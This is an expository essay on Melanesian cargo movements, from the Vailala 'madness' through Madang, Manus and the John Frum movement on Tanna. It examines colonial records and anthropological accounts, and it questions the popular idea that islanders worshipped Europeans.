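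The trances attracted the most attention. People twitched, moaned and spoke a mixture of Pidgin and nonsense syllables. They called this speech "Djaman" (German) and said it rose from the stomach of its own accord. They called anyone in this state a "Head-he-go-round man" in Pidgin. In December 1922 Williams and several others displeased a young man named Karoa by entering the movement's house in Vailala without consulting him. Karoa harangued them in words nobody could understand, then stamped round the flagpole shouting "Hurry up!" and "Come on boy!" Williams noticed that many of these phrases had a "plantation ring".

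Followers also burned amulets and other sacred objects and gave up the old ceremonies, including male initiation. Most told Williams that the Head-he-go-round men had ordered this. Some mentioned the missionaries, and others said they had too much work for the white man.

### Whom the rites addressed

The feasts and the presents on the platforms were for the dead. Some followers also had visions of God or Christ. A man named Hareha told Murray that the sky had opened and Jesus Christ had "gone through his head", and villagers said their flags were for "making Christmas". Followers copied parts of the ritual from white men, such as the drill, the flagpole and the tea table, but none of the episodes Kohn and Lienhardt quote includes an offering to a living European.

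Mistaking white men for ancestors counts as attributing divinity to them in the wide sense. Williams explained the mistake as an effort to make sense of "a totally strange variety of humanity", so he traced it to the newcomers' appearance and not to their machines. The steamer and the axes appeared in the prophecy as property that the ancestors were sending. The prophecy also shows little sign of deference to the white men, since it predicted that they would leave.

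Lienhardt thinks the trances were incidental and that followers mainly wanted to possess European power and wealth in full, and often to be reunited with their dead. He quotes an official report from 1894 that fits this reading. A man named Tokerua warned villagers of a great wave and told them to kill their pigs and move to the hills. He said that afterwards he would form a new government and have a steamer like the governor's yacht, only larger. The villagers killed 300 or 400 pigs. Tokerua evidently admired the yacht, but he wanted to replace the governor rather than worship him.

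### Williams's diagnosis and its critics

Williams used the language of illness throughout his report. He thought the movement spread by imitation, and he borrowed from the psychologist William McDougall the idea of "mob psychology", in which an excited group loses all self-control. He sorted the Head-he-go-round men into three groups by how much control they had over their state. Some fell into it involuntarily and might be mentally ill. Others brought it on deliberately and then surrendered to it. A third group faked it, and he believed he could spot them because their faces did not look "nervy".

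Kohn points out that Williams (1923) devoted the whole second half of the 78-page *The Vailala madness and the destruction of native ceremonies* to the lost ceremonies. Williams believed Papuans needed them as an emotional outlet. He also held the functionalist view, then new in anthropology, that the parts of a culture depend on one another, so removing one could cause the rest to collapse. He proposed reviving the ceremonies and having officials "ridicule and discredit" the movement's leaders, whom he called "Automaniacs". The Lieutenant-Governor, J. H. P. Murray, did not go that far. He was willing to bar the leaders from becoming village constables and to allow police action against them for sorcery, but he wanted nothing done that might look like government opposition to Christianity.

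Walter Strong, the medical officer who wrote the preface to Williams's report, took the movement more seriously than Williams did. He called it "a present-day example of the beginnings of a creed and ritual" and suggested that Islam had begun in a similar psychological atmosphere. Tabani's *Archiving a Prophecy* quotes this along with a 1928 warning by Robert Marett, who had been Williams's tutor at Oxford. Marett recalled the "unfortunate precedent of Pontius Pilate" and advised governments to be wary of using police methods against new religions. Neither man defended the movement's beliefs. Marett still expected "remedial action" after a scientific diagnosis, and he thought the administration had to "save the native from himself".

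Williams later softened his view. In "The Vailala Madness in Retrospect" (1934), which Kohn quotes, he wrote that the offerings and messages had "the markings of genuine ritual". The collapse he had feared had not happened, and by 1931 some of the old ceremonies were reappearing. Kohn wonders whether Williams would have been as generous if the movement had still been strong.

He also reported in 1934 that its doctrines were passing "into the form of legends". According to the encyclopedia entry *Vailala Madness*, people continued to remember the movement as an idealized time of wonders. These memories are poor evidence of what anyone saw in 1919, for the same reason that Komunto's prophecy of flying foxes is poor evidence from the Highlands. But they suggest that some people did not regard the years of waiting as a mistake, even though the steamer never came.

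### What the officials could and could not know

Murray's reports, dated September 1919 to May 1920, are reliable on when the drilling and flag-raising happened, but less so on other points, including who started the movement. Murray named a man called Kori as the founder. Williams, after interviewing local people, insisted it was Evara, from the lower Vailala, who was very proud of having been first. Kohn objects that both officials assumed the "madness" spread from a single founder, and that Williams did not discuss how colonial rule might have contributed to the movement.

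Williams noted that the village of Orokolo resisted the movement while Arihave, a mile away, was a "hot bed" of it, but he did not investigate why. People in both villages had presumably seen much the same ships and white men, so the sight of them can't explain why only one village joined.

The officials were in a worse position to report what people believed. Murray suspected "hidden motives" behind the madness, feared subversion, and had already arrested a number of suspects on the day he questioned Hareha. He recorded that Hareha came forward "very frightened", which, Lienhardt remarks, is not entirely surprising. A man in that position had good reason to talk about Jesus Christ and say little about driving out the whites. Williams thought that Papuans who failed to explain a ceremony had "nothing to reveal", and wrote that "the poor native hates thinking", so he was unlikely to press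 them for an explanation.

It is unclear how the government treated the movement. Tabani describes a policy of non-interference. The anthropologist Glynn Cochrane wrote in 1970 that the administration had broken the movement's organization by imprisoning its leaders, but he gave no source, and Williams never mentioned it. Kohn leaves the question open. Murray's arrests show that officials interfered at the start, but a few arrests don't show that a government campaign ended the movement.

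Officials became more alarmed from the 1940s. According to a survey in Scientific American, some movements were so well organized that they brought "the work of government to a standstill". Tabani finds that administrators then watched and suppressed the movements far more systematically, and that officials on Tanna wrote thousands of pages about John Frum. These files record much more than Murray's did, but villagers who knew that a report could lead to prison had even more reason to be careful about what they said.

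Scholars have still explained the Vailala movement despite the thin record. Kohn shows that the anthropologist Anthony Wallace's theory of cultural stress fits Williams's account neatly, as does Theodore Schwartz's theory that Melanesians felt deprived of what they could legitimately expect. Worsley also found support in the account for his view that the movements were protests against colonial rule. Because Williams's selective description fits all three theories, it can't do much to decide between them.

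### Bird's letter and the anthropologists

*Pacific Islands Monthly*, a news magazine for the colonies, still used the old name in December 1935, when Lett (1935) described the movement in *"Vailala Madness" Wave of Religious Fanaticism That Swept Papua in 1919*. In November 1945 the magazine printed a letter from Norris Mervyn Bird, an "old Territories resident" who feared new outbreaks after the war. Lindstrom identifies this letter as the first printed use of "cargo cult".

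Bird wrote that what was "generally known as 'Vailala Madness', or 'Cargo Cult'" stemmed directly from "religious teaching of equality, and its resulting sense of injustice". He also worried about the upheavals of the war and the more liberal colonial government that followed it. He added that the New Guinea native was "by his very nature" peculiarly susceptible. The term therefore first appeared in print in an argument against teaching colonized people that they were equal to others. Bird blamed preachers for their sense of injustice and did not consider that it might have come from the way whites treated them. His "generally known" also suggests that settlers were already using the phrase in conversation. Despite his hostility, he reported the islanders' own complaint that white men were intercepting the ancestors' ships.

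The anthropologists Lucy Mair and Ian Hogbin brought the term into their discipline. Both had been consultants during the war and lectured at the Australian Army School of Civil Affairs in Canberra. Mair used it in *Australia in New Guinea* (1948) and Hogbin in *Transformation Scene* (1951). Lindstrom thinks it replaced "Vailala Madness" because it was tied to no particular place, used the more dignified "cult" instead of "madness", and alliterated. Colleagues and journalists soon applied it to almost any organized village movement with religious and political aims, including earlier ones such as the Vailala movement. By 1952 Ida Leeson, a librarian at the South Pacific Commission, had enough material for a substantial bibliography.

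Mair left out Bird's complaint about sermons. She thought the movements were driven by "hopeless envy of the European with his immensely higher material standards". This explanation is kinder than a diagnosis of madness, but it takes "cargo" literally, as goods, and makes the movements sound like a misunderstanding that better schooling in hard work and manufacturing could correct.

### Feynman and the popular metaphor

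The physicist Richard Feynman applied the term outside anthropology in a 1974 commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, using "cargo cult science" for work that follows "all the apparent precepts and forms of scientific investigation" but lacks something essential, "because the planes don't land". Programmers later adopted the phrase. Lindstrom's *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* (2013) quotes a Wikipedia definition of "cargo cult programming" as the ritual inclusion of code that serves no real purpose.

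Lindstrom has collected such uses for decades. In his 1993 book he found that critics would call almost anything a cargo cult if a group wanted something and the critic could dismiss either the desire or the method as irrational. He summed up the typical story as "a tragic relationship between rational ends and irrational means". By 2009 bloggers had stretched the term beyond even this loose definition, applying it to the Obama administration's economics and to baseball's admiration for pitchers who finish their games. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has since applied it to the expectation of superhuman AI.

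Feynman's version assumes that the imitators copy outward forms without understanding what makes them work. This is a useful warning to scientists, even those who know nothing about Melanesia, but it omits the role of dead ancestors at Vailala. People there put up flagpoles to receive messages from ancestors who, they believed, had the goods and wanted to send them. They did not think that a pole attracts ships. They were wrong about the steamer, but the flagpole had a purpose in their plan, unlike a useless line of code in a program.

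Feynman's metaphor also differs from the popular claim that people worship technologically superior newcomers, because it describes people copying them. Both draw on the same movements. The officials at Vailala saw a great deal of copying. Karoa shouted what sounds like an overseer's orders at a flagpole. He may have been mocking white men or borrowing their authority, but nothing in Williams's description suggests that he was praying to them.

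Some people now use the term admiringly. Lindstrom found rock bands and artists who call themselves cargo cultists because they see the islanders as rebels against modern commerce. In Melanesia it is still mostly an insult, and politicians use it against their rivals. According to the publisher's summary of Lindstrom's *Cargo Cult* (1993), leaders of more than one political movement there have felt obliged to deny being cargo cultists.

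## Fieldwork on cargo movements in Madang and Manus

The officials who reported on Vailala seldom learned what its followers believed. Anthropologists who did long fieldwork in New Guinea after the Second World War had a better chance of finding out what people in such movements believed. Their best-known studies come from Madang, on the north coast of the mainland, and from Manus, a group of islands farther north.

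In *Road Belong Cargo* (1964), the anthropologist Peter Lawrence divides the history of cargo beliefs in southern Madang between 1871 and 1950 into five phases. In each phase, people had a different theory of where European goods came from and so a different plan for getting them. The title is Pidgin for the way to get cargo. Glazier, in an encyclopedia article on cargo cults, calls Lawrence's study "by far the most sophisticated". The study's early chapters rely heavily on memory, though, because Lawrence began his fieldwork only in 1949.

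### Miklouho-Maclay and the Germans

The Russian naturalist Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay was the first European to live on this coast. He landed at Astrolabe Bay in September 1871, built a hut near the village of Bongu and stayed for fifteen months, then came back in 1876 for well over a year. According to Lawrence, people took him for a deity and thought he had the power to make his steel axes, cloth and new food plants. In this phase, people believed that cargo came from Europeans because Europeans were gods, and that they could get it by staying on good terms with them.

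Miklouho-Maclay's diaries partly support this. They record that people called him the man from the moon. On one of his first visits to a village, men shot arrows past his head and held spears to his face, and he lay down on a mat and went to sleep. Later he set fire to alcohol in a saucer. It looked like burning water, and the onlookers begged him not to burn the sea. During his second stay, a man named Saul asked him whether he could die. Miklouho-Maclay handed him a spear and told him to find out, but Saul refused.

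Saul's question suggests that he still hadn't made up his mind about Miklouho-Maclay after knowing him for years. People also showed Miklouho-Maclay some deference. When people near Bongu were preparing to attack a village that they blamed for deaths by sorcery, he warned that a war would bring disaster on everyone, and they called off the attack. They seem to have believed that he could cause an earthquake. Worship is harder to establish, because people brought him food but also gave food to human neighbours whose friendship they wanted.

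Miklouho-Maclay's diaries are the only record from the time, and he knew that his reputation protected him and chose not to correct it. Lawrence's other witnesses spoke nearly eighty years after the landing. From this evidence, it is fairly safe to conclude that many people thought Miklouho-Maclay was more than human, but much less certain which being they took him for.

The Germans benefited from this at first. Otto Finsch, who explored the coast in 1884 before Germany annexed it, used Miklouho-Maclay's name to get a friendly reception. A German company then took land for plantations. Lawrence writes that people saw the Germans as deities too, but hostile ones, and that by about 1900 they had decided Europeans were human.

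This is the closest any Melanesian case comes to the popular claim. The belief lasted about a generation, longer than anything Willis recorded in the Highlands. But people in Madang stopped seeing Europeans as gods even though nobody there had learned how to make steel or cloth, and European goods were as mysterious as ever.

### Kilibob, God and the old gods

People reasoned that if Europeans were human, someone else must have made their goods. Between about 1900 and 1914, they found the maker in an old story about two brothers, Kilibob and Manup, who quarrelled and sailed away. In the version that explained cargo, one brother offered people on the coast a choice of a rifle or a bow, and a dinghy or a canoe. They chose the bow and the canoe, so he gave the rifle and the dinghy to the white men. In this account, Europeans had been lucky to receive the gifts of a New Guinea god. People hoped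 that a brother would return with cargo for them, including rifles. Villagers near the town of Madang planned a rising against the Germans in 1904. The Germans accused them of planning another in 1912 and deported many of them.

After Australia seized the colony in 1914, people turned to the missions in larger numbers. From then until about 1933, according to Lawrence, they thought the Christian God made cargo in heaven, and they worked out the details from the Bible. In their version, God gave Adam and Eve tinned meat, bags of rice and steel tools, then took them away when the couple sinned. He later gave them to Noah. But Noah's son Ham offended his father, so God sent Ham to New Guinea without cargo and let his brothers, the ancestors of the Europeans, keep theirs.

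On this theory, God had sent the missionaries to put things right. People went to church, gave up sorcery and polygamy, and accepted baptism, expecting cargo in return. They obeyed the European missionaries as God's messengers, but they prayed to God.

When no cargo came, people began to say that the missionaries had held back part of the truth. Between 1933 and 1945, several prophets combined the Bible with the story of the brothers. The followers of one movement said that Jesus was one of the brothers and that Europeans were holding him prisoner near Sydney. They slaughtered their pigs and camped in the cemeteries for weeks, waiting for him to escape. Another prophet, Tagarab, taught that Kilibob was the true God and that the missionaries had lied about him. He said Kilibob would soon arrive with an army of ancestors who looked like Japanese soldiers. Japanese soldiers did land in December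 1942, which must have greatly raised Tagarab's standing, but they shot him in 1944 as they retreated.

In the last phase Lawrence identifies, which ended in 1950, people gave up on Christianity and turned to the old gods of New Guinea. They now said that the missionaries had carried these gods off to Australia, where the gods made cargo for white people. To bring the gods home, followers revived ceremonies that the missions had suppressed, and laid out food and flowers for them on tables.

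### Why Europeans had to have a secret

Lawrence argued that all these theories were reasonable, given what people in Madang already believed. They assumed that valuable knowledge came from gods rather than from human thought. They believed, for example, that a god had invented taro and taught their ancestors how to grow it, along with a secret name or spell. They also thought labour achieved little without ritual. A man had to clear and plant his garden, but he also needed the spell to make the taro grow. If a neighbour grew better taro, people assumed he probably knew a better spell.

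People applied these assumptions to Europeans. Nobody in Madang manufactured cloth or tinned meat. These goods came by ship, already packed, and the Europeans who received them seemed to do very little physical work. They wrote on paper, and more goods arrived. If great wealth requires special knowledge, and special knowledge comes from a god together with a ritual, then some god must have given Europeans a ritual for cargo. Europeans had not taught it to anyone in New Guinea, so they must be keeping it secret.

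The conclusion follows from the premises, and the description of European work was fair given what people in Madang could see. The mistake was in the general assumptions about knowledge and labour, which people had little reason to question in everyday life. They could always explain a bad harvest by saying that someone had got the spell wrong or that a sorcerer had interfered.

People could explain the failure of a cargo ritual by saying that they had addressed the wrong god or performed the wrong rite, or that their teacher had lied to them. Each explanation gave them something else to try. In 1988 Lawrence compared the people who worked out what to try next to theologians in a back room, "seeking for a new formula when the last one was proved wrong".

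He heard the theory himself from the Garia, an inland people who wanted to build an airstrip. They told him that he would "open the road of the cargo" by contacting God, who would send their ancestors and his to Sydney with goods. His relatives there would ship the goods to Madang, and he would hand them out. The airstrip would save people from carrying everything. The Garia hoped to make use of a well-connected European, but they expected God and the dead to supply the goods.

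Lawrence's five dated phases may be tidier than the beliefs were. He reconstructed the early phases with people who had lived through the later ones, and people did not all change their minds at once. He may also have made his informants more consistent than they were, since few people anywhere could list their assumptions about knowledge. But other writers also recorded a belief that Europeans were withholding something, so he did not invent it. Bird had already reported that islanders accused white men of intercepting cargo, and Smith, in *Cargo cults, chance and conspiracy*, describes a similar belief in Manus. People there hoped their ancestors would bring back magical knowledge for creating wealth, which they said white settlers were conspiring to keep from them.

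### Yali

Yali, from the village of Sor on the Rai Coast, east of Astrolabe Bay, was the man most closely associated with the return to the old gods. He had spent much of his life working for Europeans. Hermann writes in *Yali (1912–1975)* that Yali worked as a hotel waiter, joined the police in 1937, and served in the war as a coastwatcher, reporting on Japanese movements. In March 1944 an American submarine landed him near Hollandia with eleven other men. The Japanese ambushed them two days later and killed five. Yali set out for the Allied lines with another soldier, a carbine and a compass, but no food or matches. He covered 120 miles and arrived alone three months later.

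The war also took Yali to Australia three times. According to Lawrence, he visited a sugar mill and a brewery, and heard about factories that tinned meat and fish. On the assumptions he had grown up with, the machinery explained only the labour, so Europeans could still have been hiding the ritual. He also saw objects from New Guinea in a Brisbane museum, and had no obvious way of knowing why Europeans had wanted them.

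An Australian officer had told New Guinean troops that they would get houses with iron roofs, electric light and motor vehicles if they helped win the war, and Yali came home taking this as a promise. He toured the Madang district, setting out rules for village life. He urged people to grow crops for sale and get an education, and predicted that the territory would govern itself. The district officer, J. K. McCarthy, supported him because Yali seemed to be promoting the government's aims. McCarthy later wrote the foreword to Lawrence's book.

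Many of the people who came to hear Yali understood him differently. Lawrence found that some believed he had died in the jungle near Hollandia and returned as a spirit, and took his talk of better houses as news of cargo. Yali had not told them this, but the belief helped him gather a following.

In 1947 the administration brought Yali to Port Moresby, the capital, where he learned that nobody was planning to supply the houses and that the government had no objection to the old ceremonies. Someone showed him a book with pictures of apes developing into human beings. Yali concluded that Europeans did not believe the story of Adam and Eve that the missionaries had taught New Guineans. He went home angry and began working with a man named Gurek, who taught that the old gods were captives in Australia, which fitted what Yali had seen in the museum.

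Yali's movement was better organized than most. It had formal offices and central control over its activities, and the anthropologist Louise Morauta contrasts it with smaller cults in the Madang area, where power was largely ad hoc. Officials found this organization useful while they trusted Yali, but it alarmed them after they lost that trust. In 1950 a court sentenced him to six months in prison for deprivation of liberty and six years for incitement to rape. The authorities released him in 1955.

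### Hermann's revision

In a 1992 article in the journal *Oceania*, Elfriede Hermann reconsidered the history of Yali's movement and its label as a "cargo cult". Her 1997 chapter, *Kastom versus cargo cult*, is about the strong feelings the subject still aroused in Madang. People who spoke of *kastom*, the Pidgin word for tradition, could present Yali as someone who had restored their way of life, while the term "cargo cult" made him sound like a fraud or a fool.

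She does not deny that strange rituals took place. Lindstrom quotes her 1992 description of women called "flower girls", who decorated tables for the movement. Yali had ritual intercourse with them, and the sexual fluids went into a bottle among the flowers on a table. Followers hoped that the ancestors would make money appear at the bottom of the bottle.

Hermann disagrees with Lawrence mainly about when the movement became a cult and how far Yali was responsible. In her biography of Yali, she describes his post-war programme as political and economic, combined with a revival of traditional religion. European observers began to call it a cargo cult at the end of the 1940s because his influence alarmed them. In her account, prison embittered Yali, and it was only after his release that he let followers who credited him with superhuman powers take over the movement. Lawrence places the turn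 to cargo ritual before the arrest.

This disagreement is hard to settle because both accounts include a revival of ceremonies before 1950. Someone who performed an old dance then might have been hoping for cargo, or might simply have been glad to dance it again. Both sets of witnesses also had reasons to be careful about what they said. Lawrence did his fieldwork around the time Yali was arrested and imprisoned. By the time Hermann asked about the movement, "cargo cult" was an insult. She found an official version of the movement's history as well as versions that people told among themselves, so they evidently changed the story depending on who was listening.

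In 2004 she argued that scholars should write "cargo cult" only "under erasure", meaning with a line through it, because the concept is inadequate. Even if Lawrence is right about the dates, her work is a useful warning against assuming that a leader believed everything his followers said about him. On either account, people used the rituals to seek help from ancestors or gods, and took orders from Yali.

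### Mambu and the "new men"

Kenelm Burridge explained the same kind of belief more by hurt than by ideas about knowledge. Mambu's movement flourished in the 1930s around Bogia, on the western side of Madang. According to Lindstrom, Mambu's followers built sheds near the cemeteries to hold the expected cargo, and temples with red flags. They abandoned the mission churches, neglected their crops, put on European clothes and underwent a second baptism.

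In the 1950s the Tangu, who lived inland from Bogia, told Burridge a story in which Mambu stowed away on a ship to Australia. The captain wanted to throw him overboard in case he discovered the white man's secret, but Mambu's former employer happened to be on board and saved him. In Australia the employer fed and clothed him, showed him the sights and gave him crates of goods to take home.

The captain was prepared to kill a man to protect the secret, while the employer treated Mambu as a guest and shared what he had. Burridge thought people wanted Europeans to behave like the employer instead of treating them with contempt. Lindstrom summarizes Burridge's conclusion as being that people wished to become "New Men". Cargo mattered as goods, but having it would also make people the equals of those who looked down on them. Burridge considered moral regeneration, including "the creation of new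 unities", the most significant theme.

This fits well with Lawrence's account. If neighbours showed respect by exchanging wealth and knowledge, Europeans who refused to share their secret were being insulting as well as selfish. The Tangu story had probably changed in twenty years of telling, so it is weaker evidence about Mambu himself. But it is good evidence of what people still wanted from Europeans in the 1950s. They did not want to worship Europeans, and in the story nobody prays even to the generous employer.

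### Paliau, the Noise and the Cemetery Cult

American forces built a huge base in Manus during the war, and the wealth and machinery of the Allied troops awed the islanders. Michael French Smith's *Paliau Movement*, an entry in CDAMM, an online dictionary of millenarian movements, describes what followed.

Paliau Maloat, a former police sergeant from the island of Baluan, came home in October 1946 with a programme he called the New Way. He wanted villages to join together and men and women to live as equals. He also wanted to abolish the large exchanges of goods that accompanied marriages. Young couples often spent years repaying the relatives who had financed these exchanges, and Paliau thought people would prosper more if they saved and invested instead.

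Paliau gave the programme a religious basis. He said Jesus had told him in a dream that missionaries and governments were hiding the full truth of Christianity, which was also the secret of white people's wealth. In his version of the Bible, Adam and Eve could create whatever they wanted by thinking of it, until they disobeyed God. He taught that people could recover this power by purifying their thoughts, but that this would take time, and he did not promise immediate cargo.

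Some of his followers were less patient. Early in 1947 a man named Wapei announced that Jesus had told him the dead would return the following Sunday with every kind of wealth whites enjoyed. People had to stop fishing and gardening and destroy their possessions. Some of the Titan, a seafaring people, destroyed even the canoes they depended on. As they waited, many began to shake violently, and people called the episode the Noise, after the Pidgin word for such shaking. The dead did not come that Sunday or the next. Wapei had said that his brothers should kill him if the prophecy failed, and one of them beheaded him while he was making a speech. Even then, some villagers began shaking again and thought they heard cargo planes. The Noise ended across the region in less than three months.

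Margaret Mead first studied Manus in 1928 and returned in 1953. Her book *New Lives for Old* (1956) treated the Noise as an exception in a movement for practical reform. Her assistant Theodore Schwartz reached a different conclusion after she left. In March 1954 his colleague Lenora Shargo heard about secret séances in the villages where the team was working. Participants were talking to the dead and collecting their relatives' bones for new cemeteries, because a ghost had brought word from Jesus that the ancestors could not return until the living did this. They anointed the bones with scented soap, Vaseline and talcum powder.

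They had kept all this from Mead, perhaps because they expected her to disapprove. Schwartz had photographed a procession with boxes of bones in December 1953 without realizing what it meant. His later account is more convincing than Mead's because he stayed long enough for people to let him attend the meetings. He argued that millenarian hopes had been part of the movement throughout and had probably been essential to Paliau's success. A visitor could therefore spend months in a village, as Mead did, and miss an active movement.

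Paliau neither supported nor condemned the Cemetery Cult at first. He was trying to win a larger elected council for Manus, and he came to fear that the cult would turn the administration against the council. In May 1954 he told a meeting, "This talk about cargo, about ghosts. I banish it now. It is finished." Everyone present raised a hand in agreement.

Paliau was more successful with the administration than Yali. Otto writes in *Sir Paliau Maloat (c. 1907–1991)* that officials detained him in April 1950 for insubordination and "spreading false reports". After pressure from local people and criticism from a United Nations mission, they decided to work with him. He led the Baluan council for most of its first fifteen years and won a seat in the territory's first House of Assembly in 1964. He dealt with Europeans as a politician deals with a government he needs. Neither Smith nor Otto reports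 that his followers prayed to Europeans, although many of those followers had watched the American base being built.

### Devotion to the leaders

In both districts, people eventually gave their own leaders something close to the devotion that, according to the popular claim, they would give to foreigners. Lo-Bos, the movement that descended from Yali's, held weekly meetings after he died in 1975. According to the encyclopedia entry *Yali Movement*, members confessed to breaking the movement's laws and received messages from Yali or the spirits.

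From 1984 Paliau called himself the last prophet of the world, and Otto writes that near the end of his life his followers gave him almost divine status as the "Melanesian Jesus". After he died in 1991, his house became a shrine, and some followers told Smith that he had been able to walk on water.

Yali and Paliau both knew European ways unusually well, which probably added to their authority. But their neighbours knew that Yali came from Sor and Paliau from Baluan, and neither man had machines that others could not explain. People's devotion to them grew out of their years of leadership and the hopes people had placed in them. Both also held public office, though their following did not always win them elections. Yali was president of the Rai Coast Council from 1964 to 1966, but he lost when he stood for the House of Assembly in 1964 and 1968. Paliau won a second term in the House in 1968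 and lost his seat in 1972.

When Smith visited Baluan in 2015, Paliau's church, Wind Nation, was finishing a large, architect-designed meeting house. It had space for a throne, presumably for Jesus or Paliau when he returned. Some members expected this soon, but the leaders did not seem to be preparing for it, and they had built the meeting house to last.

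## John Frum and Prince Philip on Tanna

Officials in New Guinea could arrest Yali and Paliau because everyone knew who they were, but officials on Tanna, in the southern New Hebrides, never settled who John Frum was. They spent sixteen years arresting his followers, including men they suspected of playing him. His movement was under way before American soldiers landed during the Second World War, among islanders who had known European goods for generations, although people who cite it today often present it as worship of those soldiers.

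*John Frum*, by Gregory and Gregory, traces this contact to Captain Cook's visit in 1774. From 1840 to 1865 Tannese men worked on sandalwood traders' boats in return for tobacco, knives and fishhooks, and by 1869 about 1,200 islanders were probably working on plantations in Queensland. The Gregorys did fieldwork on Tanna in 1976 and 1977, when people still bitterly remembered "Tanna Law", the regime that Presbyterian missionaries and their island allies had run in the early twentieth century. It restricted kava drinking, dancing and marriage exchanges between villages, even for people who had never converted. The Gregorys' informants said that its police beat people and that some prisoners died of exhaustion while breaking stone for roads. Few documents survive to check these claims, and the informants disliked the mission, but the restrictions are not in doubt.

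Some islanders were resisting well before John Frum appeared. In 1923 Yasu, who had walked away from forced labour, shot dead a police helper who came to fetch him. A songwriter, Yeru, foretold that the Presbyterians would decline and that a man would come to help people keep their customs. The Gregorys learned of these songs decades later, so people may have made the prophecy more specific after the event, as Komunto's neighbours in the Highlands seem to have done with his flying foxes.

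### The meetings at Green Point

James Nicol, the British district agent, first recorded John Frum's name in November 1940, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *John Frum Movement Timeline*. He was investigating the theft of some goats, which somebody had been feeding to people who gathered at Green Point, on the south-west coast, to dance for John Frum.

*Cult and Culture* (Lindstrom 1981) describes the figure Nicol heard about as wearing white trousers, a long-sleeved shirt and a hat with a veil, and speaking in a strange voice. Lindstrom lived on Tanna for twenty months in 1978 and 1979, and most of the older men who had gone to Green Point told him they had seen John Frum, or at least heard his voice from inside a house. Other pilgrims claimed to have shaken his hand.

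At first John Frum told people to work together and to obey the government and the missionaries. His message soon changed. In 1949 Patrick O'Reilly, a Catholic missionary and scholar, published a list of the early prophecies and commands:

- Tanna would become flat and join the neighbouring islands of Aneityum and Erromango.
- Everyone would become young, and illness would disappear.
- Nobody would have to work any longer, because John Frum would provide new money.
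- European missionaries, traders and officials would leave, and so would people from other islands.
- People had to throw away their colonial money and revive *kastom*, or island tradition, including kava, dancing and polygamy.

The list does not mention ships or aircraft full of goods. Even the new money had a political purpose. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, it was supposed to make sure the Europeans left.

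The French ethnographer Jean Guiart, who studied the movement in 1952, later doubted the list. Lindstrom, in *Jean Guiart’s Contacts culturels*, reports that Guiart thought O'Reilly had got it from a gullible priest who was new to the island. Guiart asked who would want his island to overturn, or would throw away money he had worked hard for. But the British files, which Tabani has studied at length, record that John Frum told people to spend all their money and stop doing casual work for Europeans, and that people rushed to the stores and killed many of their cattle and pigs. In May 1941 Nicol wrote that it all came down to "the old slogan 'Tanna for the Tannese'". So there is evidence from the time that followers wanted to be rid of the Europeans, although some of O'Reilly's other items may have been exaggerated as they were retold.

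On Sunday 11 May 1941, the churches on Tanna were almost empty. A 1939 census had counted 3,381 Presbyterians on the island, but only a handful came, and many Catholics and Seventh-day Adventists also stayed away. People had begun to drink kava openly, and according to the Gregorys, whether a man drank it became a sign of whether he supported John Frum or the mission.

### A man, a spirit or a broom

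Nicol believed a few tricksters were fooling their neighbours. He had the houses at Green Point burned, the leaders arrested, and one of them, Manehevi, left naked and chained to a tree as an example. One of the first two men he arrested eventually confessed to dressing up as John Frum. This did not discourage the followers, and the movement spread to other villages.

The Gregorys favour a different man, Jack Kohu, who came from Green Point and had been a policeman in Port Vila, the capital of the New Hebrides, in the 1930s. They suggest that he first used a disguise to get a free chicken or two, then to get another village's goats, and then found himself leading a serious opposition. This fits Nicol's inquiry into the goats. But their informants were speaking more than thirty years later, when people also said that Kohu's body had vanished from its grave. More than one man may have played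 John Frum. In the 1950s another leader, Nakomaha, impersonated a mysterious stranger called "Captain World".

Whoever the man under the veil was, the pilgrims may have thought they were meeting a spirit, since people on Tanna expected ancestors and other spirits to appear to them. Guiart thought John Frum was a new form of Karaperamun, an old spirit of the island's highest mountain. Lindstrom points out that "Frum" resembles *urumun*, a word for a spirit medium in one of the local languages. Others derive the name from "broom", because he would sweep the whites off the island, and Tabani notes that some Tannese still call him John Broom. Lindstrom doubts the popular explanation that he was "John from America". The timing also counts against it, since the first known mention of America in the movement came about ten months after Nicol recorded the name.

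### The Americans

That mention was in a letter from Joe Nalpin, a Tannese policeman in Port Vila, which reached his father's village in September 1941. Nalpin told people to build a house for John Frum, who would send his son to America to bring back "the King". Japan had not yet attacked Pearl Harbor. Lindstrom calls the choice of America "a successful shot in the dark" and suggests that it may have appealed because it was neither Britain nor France.

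An American fleet reached Port Vila on 17 March 1942. More than half a million servicemen eventually passed through the New Hebrides, which had fewer than 60,000 indigenous inhabitants. Almost every Tannese man worked at the bases for at least three months. The pay was only about 25 cents a day, because the French did not want plantation wages to rise. But the Americans also provided food and beds, and some gave away clothes, pans and cigarettes. The Black soldiers among the troops made a strong impression on the Tannese.

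American wealth and machinery clearly affected what people hoped for. Men told Lindstrom that they had admired the soldiers' possessions, their generosity and the machines that cleared gardens easily. In August 1942 Nicol reported that nearly the whole island was willing to work for the Americans, because people firmly believed that John Frum would come from America. Some began to predict that American soldiers would land on Tanna, and the movement's followers became more interested in goods. The bases help explain how the movement changed after 1942, but they cannot explain why it began.

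In October 1943 a leader named Neloiag had his followers clear an airfield in the north of Tanna so that American planes could land soldiers. He called himself John Frum's spokesman and an ally of "Rusefel", the king of America. According to the British files, he threatened to have people shot if they did not help. The government sent 45 men of the New Hebrides Defence Force, accompanied by two American officers. The troops arrested 56 islanders. One of the officers, Major Samuel Patten, told a crowd of about two hundred that the United States had no plans to land soldiers and did not need an airfield. The troops then fired machine guns and rifles at Neloiag's notice board.

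Patten had the uniform and the authority to speak for America, and the guns made the gap in technology obvious, but people still did not believe him. In 1957 the captain of a visiting American ship told followers that Americans had to work for what they owned, and he did not persuade them either. Islanders preferred what their own leaders said about America. If they had been ready to defer to Americans as gods, these speeches should have carried great weight.

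### Arrests and surveillance

The government arrested more than 140 men between 1940 and 1956. The usual charge was "spreading false rumours", and the Gregorys list cases in which men were charged for saying very little. In 1943 a man got three months in prison for saying that the mountains were full of soldiers who would come out to help John Frum. In 1947, after trouble near Sulphur Bay, on the east coast, officials banished fourteen men and broke up their two villages. They told the men's wives to remarry because they would never see their husbands again.

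The same year, the British Resident Commissioner forbade Europeans to discuss John Frum, especially with islanders, but his own officials wrote about him extensively. Tabani counts 620 sub-files for 1941 to 1957, and more than a thousand pages for 1951 alone. He compared the reports with what people told him on Tanna and found nearly all the details correct.

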